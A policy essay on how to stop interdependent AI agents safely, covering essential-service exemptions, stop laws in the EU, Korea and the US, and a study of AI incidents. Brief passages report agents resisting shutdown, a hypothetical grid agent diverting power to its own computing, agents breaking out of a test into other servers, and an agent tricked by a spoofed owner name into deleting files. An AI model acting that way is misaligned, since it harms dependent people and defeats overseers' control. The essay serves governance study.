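Exempt agents would have the same problem. Suppose 100 agents in a market of 10,000 do essential work. If each needs three other agents, each of which needs three more, the list of exempt agents grows to 1,300. One more step brings it to 4,000. The real number would be smaller, because agents share suppliers and a clinic that can use any of five hauliers needs only one of them. But someone has to trace these connections before the pause, and the connections change whenever an agent switches suppliers.

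If the list of exemptions is too short, the circuit breaker stops essential work by accident, but a complete list may exempt so many agents that the cascade continues. In the example, lorries deliver the medicines, so haulage has to be on the list even though it is one of the three markets in trouble.

Writing the list takes time as well. In 1933, the Treasury was still settling details after the bank holiday had begun, such as whether whole grain counted as food. A U.S. Government Printing Office collection (1933) lists 32 regulations and 13 interpretations by the end of March. Bankers could use their judgement in the meantime, but a breaker that acts within seconds needs its list in advance.

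The 1933 wording is still a useful model because it exempted purposes rather than particular banks. One purchasing agent may order both insulin and shampoo, and only the insulin orders need to continue. But a small-town banker could see whether a customer was buying medicine, whereas an agent market would have to rely on labels, and agents would have an incentive to label shampoo as medicine so they could keep trading. Under DeepMind's proposal, agents would register roles linked to what they may do, so a market could limit the "medical supplies" role to approved sellers and products. That seems feasible for medicines but much harder for something like credit.

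Tomašev and colleagues don't say who should draw up the list, but they warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central bodies that run such a market. The list would be an obvious target because a company on it could keep trading while its competitors waited. Elected governments have the best claim to decide which services people cannot do without, but the market's operator would need to tell them which agents those services use. Two rules might reduce lobbying for a place on the list. Anyone on it could be required to maintain a fallback that works without agents, which would make being listed less attractive. Exemptions could also expire. The Treasury ended its own on 18 March 1933 (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1933), after most of the banking system had reopened.

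### When an essential agent misbehaves

Exempting essential agents from the pause makes sense if the agents work properly and the danger comes from how they react to one another, as in the ordering cascade. It is much more dangerous if the agents themselves are faulty. If they all run on one faulty model, the essential agents are faulty too, and the pause stops all the agents except those that can do the most harm.

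Something similar happened in April 2020, when large American meat plants became centres of infection. They were essential to the food supply, but they were spreading the disease that the closures were meant to contain. At the end of the month, President Trump ordered them to stay open. Many continued with precautions such as screens between workers, which is closer to a limited mode than to stopping or carrying on as before.

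The bank holiday offers a better solution, which is to separate the service from its provider. Communities could do without any particular insolvent bank as long as they still had banking services. The Emergency Banking Act let officials appoint a conservator to run an insolvent bank while sound banks served everyone else. For an agent, this would mean giving its accounts and permissions to another company's agent that runs on a different model.

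Moving work to other agents requires spare capacity. The banks that reopened in the first days held about 90% of deposits, so the sound banks were large enough to carry the rest of the system. If a model that runs 60% of the agents in an essential service is shut down, the agents on other models would have to do two and a half times their normal work. Limits on market share would help, and DeepMind's proposal already includes measures against agent monopolies for other reasons. The new agent must also be able to continue half-finished work, which Claude Opus 4.8 could not do when it replaced Fable 5 in the middle of Gene Kim's project.

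### Keeping people and simple software ready

The third premise fails if a substitute is always available. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain essential services during an AI-related interruption. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they could restore them. This reply is probably the strongest of the three, because it still works when the essential agents are faulty.

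The cost of keeping people ready to take over depends on which work has to continue during a pause. Suppose a food wholesaler has replaced 100 order clerks with agents, and 30 clerks could handle the urgent orders during a pause. Those 30 will lose their skills unless they process real orders in normal times, so the wholesaler has to keep paying them every year, and competitors that don't keep clerks can charge less. As with the fallback in a group of robots with different owners, this arrangement is unlikely to last unless a rule requires it of everyone.

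A cheaper option is a simple program that repeats last week's order at last week's price if purchasing agents stop. Many shops could get through several days this way, and the program is easy to verify. Buyers, suppliers and hauliers could agree in advance, through ordinary contracts, to switch to the same plan when a pause begins, which would give them a full joint fallback. This would also have ended the ordering cascade, because last week's orders came to 100 a minute and the goods were available.

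It would not work in a real shortage, when last week's quantities are no longer available and someone has to decide who goes without. Work that differs every time, such as diagnosing a patient or repairing a damaged power line, has no equivalent fallback. In those services a trained person has to replace the agents, so agents can safely take over only as much work as the remaining staff could do without them for as long as the pause lasts.

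## Laws that require AI systems to halt in a safe state

The best-known law on stopping AI is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement depends on a safe state existing, but the Act neither defines one nor specifies how to reach it.

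The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to build in the stop function. The deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses the system, has to assign people to oversee it. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so an agent that orders stock for a shop would probably not count. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

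In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez points out that the Act leaves open who may order a halt, on what evidence, and who is liable if the stop fails or does harm. No public authority can halt a system itself. A deployer with reason to think a system is risky must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the regulator. The regulator can then make the company fix, withdraw or recall the system, but may allow up to 15 working days, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

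These rules also deal with one system at a time. Suppose 50 companies run agents that depend on one another, and each agent has a stop button that saves its files and leaves no command half sent. Pressing all 50 buttons at once could still leave a clinic without supplies.

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Perez compares agentic AI with three older technologies, each of which needs a different kind of stop. The escalator is the simplest because the danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, people may not press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the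 same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order because it contains hot, pressurised or reacting material, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an explosion or toxic release. Engineers work out this order in advance and install automatic systems that bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. American law reserves emergency shutdowns for qualified operators, and a court that orders dangerous work to stop must still let the employer do so "in a safe and orderly manner".

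IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. For a software agent, category 0 might mean revoking its credentials at once. Category 1 might mean refusing new work, finishing or reversing open transactions, and only then revoking the credentials.

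Whether an immediate or a controlled stop is better depends on how quickly the fault does harm. Suppose a faulty purchasing agent loses $500 a minute and has 30 half-finished orders that will each cost $200 to sort out if the agent stops abruptly. An immediate stop costs $6,000. A controlled stop costs $2,500 if it takes five minutes, but more than the immediate stop if it takes over twelve. Article 14 leaves this choice to the provider, who may know nothing about the deployer's orders.

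A stopped train is a danger to the next one. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and put small explosive charges on the rail. The driver of any train that set one off had to stop and treat the absence of a further signal as a sign of danger. The effect of a modern passenger alarm also depends on where the train is. The alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

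This arrangement works only if passengers know that somebody has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

A system must also stay safe after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes. The train stayed in place because a running locomotive supplied its air brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. The parked train's safety had depended on an engine that other people had good reason to switch off. AI agents could have the same problem if their safe state depends on another company's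 agents continuing to run.

### Six places to stop an agent

Agentic AI is Perez's fourth type, and combines the difficulties of the other three. Different companies control different parts of an agent, stopping one part may leave others running, and the agent may resist. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

| Place | Who usually controls it | Limits of stopping there |
|---|---|---|
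| The language model's output | Model provider | Other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
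| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover the purchase of chips, not their operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut may destroy the logs |

Some agents also stop too readily. In one documented case, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights.

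Even stopping an agent at all six places would not undo what it has already done. In a scenario that Perez describes, an agent that controls a country's electricity allocation diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Operators can halt the agent, but the plants regain capacity only over several days, and the population has no other supply. Such dependence on desalination is realistic. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

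Suppose the country's tanks hold two days' water and the plants need four days to recover. Restarting the agent would not help, so the halt is safe only if wells or tankers can cover the other two days. The agent may meet any technical definition of a safe state throughout. Halting it would have been a good fallback before the plants went down, so the law would need to set the trigger early enough to protect the water supply.

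### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since 2020. To prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", the head of any central government agency can request a shutdown from anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides a service based on it. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

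This gives public authorities a power over running systems that the EU has not given its own authorities. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency might request a stop that the company cannot carry out. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and no dedicated institution supports it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

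The exception for good cause might protect people who depend on a system. For example, a hospital could argue that stopping the agent that controls its drug pumps would endanger patients. But it would have to argue this during the emergency, unless it had settled the matter with the authorities beforehand.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If that fails, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Both parties there are interested in kill switches, but divided government makes the timing uncertain, according to Crowell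 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The bill would apply to companies that offer others AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, the pursuit of a goal that the developer did not intend, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

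The bill comes closer than Article 14 to addressing the harm that a stop can do. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model or moving dependent work to a backup system. This duty applies only to the rule-making. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to check first how it would affect people who depend on the system.

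A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its activity data. It would also have to notify users as soon as practicable, which could be after their agents had stopped. Nobody would have to preserve the users' unfinished work. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for restarting.

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's emergency power might not have covered either case. Its list of covered incidents does not include a user getting around a model's safeguards, as happened with Fable 5. The list also excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in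 a test. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers, but Congress could easily settle the question in the bill's text.

The penalties may also be too small to deter a company from defying an emergency order, which could cost it up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it might lose less by defying the order than by obeying it. The government could go to court, but that takes time.

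### Gaps in forty sets of rules

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding duties or powers to stop something: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law, two Chinese regulations and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running AI system. Most of the other four provide for suspending a service or a customer's right to use it.

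None of the forty laws fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when they may restart, though some cover part of this. Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities most clearly, since developers and providers must act after a serious incident and the authorities can also require a suspension. One of the Chinese regulations requires a provider that stops a service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records.

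The survey leaves out laws for particular industries, such as the rules for robotaxi fleets, and some of these handle stopping much better. For example, when the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, so the whole fleet could stop safely. It lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Stopping these aircraft was easier than stopping an agent population, because the regulator knew which aircraft were affected and a landed aircraft does not depend on the others.

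### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often stops happen in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents according to fixed instructions. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez set rules in advance for resolving disagreements and decided the hard cases personally.

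Excluding cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213 incidents. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

The database collects things that went wrong, so quiet, successful stops are less likely to appear in it. The 80% figure is therefore not the failure rate for all attempts to stop AI. The study also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For instance, it recorded no stop when a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

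In 632 of the 972 cases, Perez concluded that a stop was possible but that the necessary legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. This result depends heavily on one coding rule, under which harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as legal gaps. Both models' outputs cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80% to 41%.

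The classifications are also uncertain. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correction. The finding that few incidents involved a stop is more reliable than the legal-technical split, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically involved no stop.

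The study is less informative about agent populations than its size suggests. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles and robots. In this group, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases, so legal authority alone would often not have been enough. The study classified no incident as impossible to stop, but none of its three main questions covered whether stopping would have been safe.

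### The case for a simple kill switch

Supporters of a simple kill switch can accept most of these criticisms and still want the law passed soon, because a crude power to stop a dangerous system is better than none, and officials without one will improvise. In June 2026, officials used an export-control order that distinguished users by nationality, which led to access being withdrawn from everyone. A power to suspend particular accounts or uses, as in Lieu's bill, would have been more precise.

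A simple switch is also clear and fast. The international standard for emergency stops on machines requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override every other function. Engineers fit emergency stops even to machines that normally need a careful shutdown, because nobody can plan for every fault. If five companies have to agree on a shutdown sequence while an agent is attacking a hospital, the delay could do more harm than an abrupt stop.

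The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both prefer a kill switch to slowing AI development, partly because a kill switch would leave companies free to build what they like.

FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two objections. Bill Gates thinks a switch is not enough and wants continuous automated monitoring. This is a good reason to add a monitor, but runtime assurance needs the switch as well. Senator John Kennedy wants the companies, not the government, to control the switch. A company knows its own system best, but it also loses money by stopping it, so a government power to stop the system is a useful backup.

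The argument for a simple switch is strongest while few essential services depend on agents. If more come to depend on them, using the switch will do more damage. Lawmakers could therefore grant the power to use a simple switch now and require regular reviews of what a full stop would interrupt.

### Making a legal stop safer

Perez would require companies to maintain a way of stopping agents at each place they control. This provides redundancy only if any one of the controls can stop the activity by itself. Suppose there are three independent controls, and each works 95% of the time. If any one is enough, the stop fails about once in 8,000 attempts. If all three are needed, it fails about once in 7. The second figure may be closer to reality, since stopping an agent in one place often leaves something running elsewhere. More controls also create more opportunities for an accidental or malicious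 stop, so each command needs authentication.

Some researchers want processors that run only while they hold a permit that a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews. A dangerous system would then stop unless someone approved its continued operation. However, a single fault in the renewal service could stop every agent that relies on those processors, including agents in hospitals.

Perez also proposes an emergency power over cloud companies and other infrastructure providers. Each order would identify the activity to stop, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting. This would fill the most obvious gap in Lieu's bill. But a cloud company may see only that a server is busy, without knowing whether the agent on it is ordering shampoo or insulin.

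An interruption plan is a better way to protect essential work. Perez wants the plan to bind every company involved in a possible stop before an agent goes into service. This is the legal proposal closest to a joint fallback. It suits a hospital with a fixed set of suppliers better than a market where agents choose new partners every hour, because in such a market the plan would soon be out of date.

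The law could also require a delay before irreversible actions take effect. If agents make 100 payments a minute and a bank holds each one for 30 minutes, staff who discover a fault can cancel the latest 3,000. In Simplex terms, the delay enlarges the recoverable set. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

None of these measures would have produced water in the desalination scenario. For that, Perez relies on the duty to keep essential services running without AI. Each sector would have to maintain a defined minimum rather than normal service, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments. Existing American rules require some hospitals, banks and utilities to plan for emergencies, but not to show that they can work without AI. Regulators could close that gap by requiring regular tests with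 the agents switched off.
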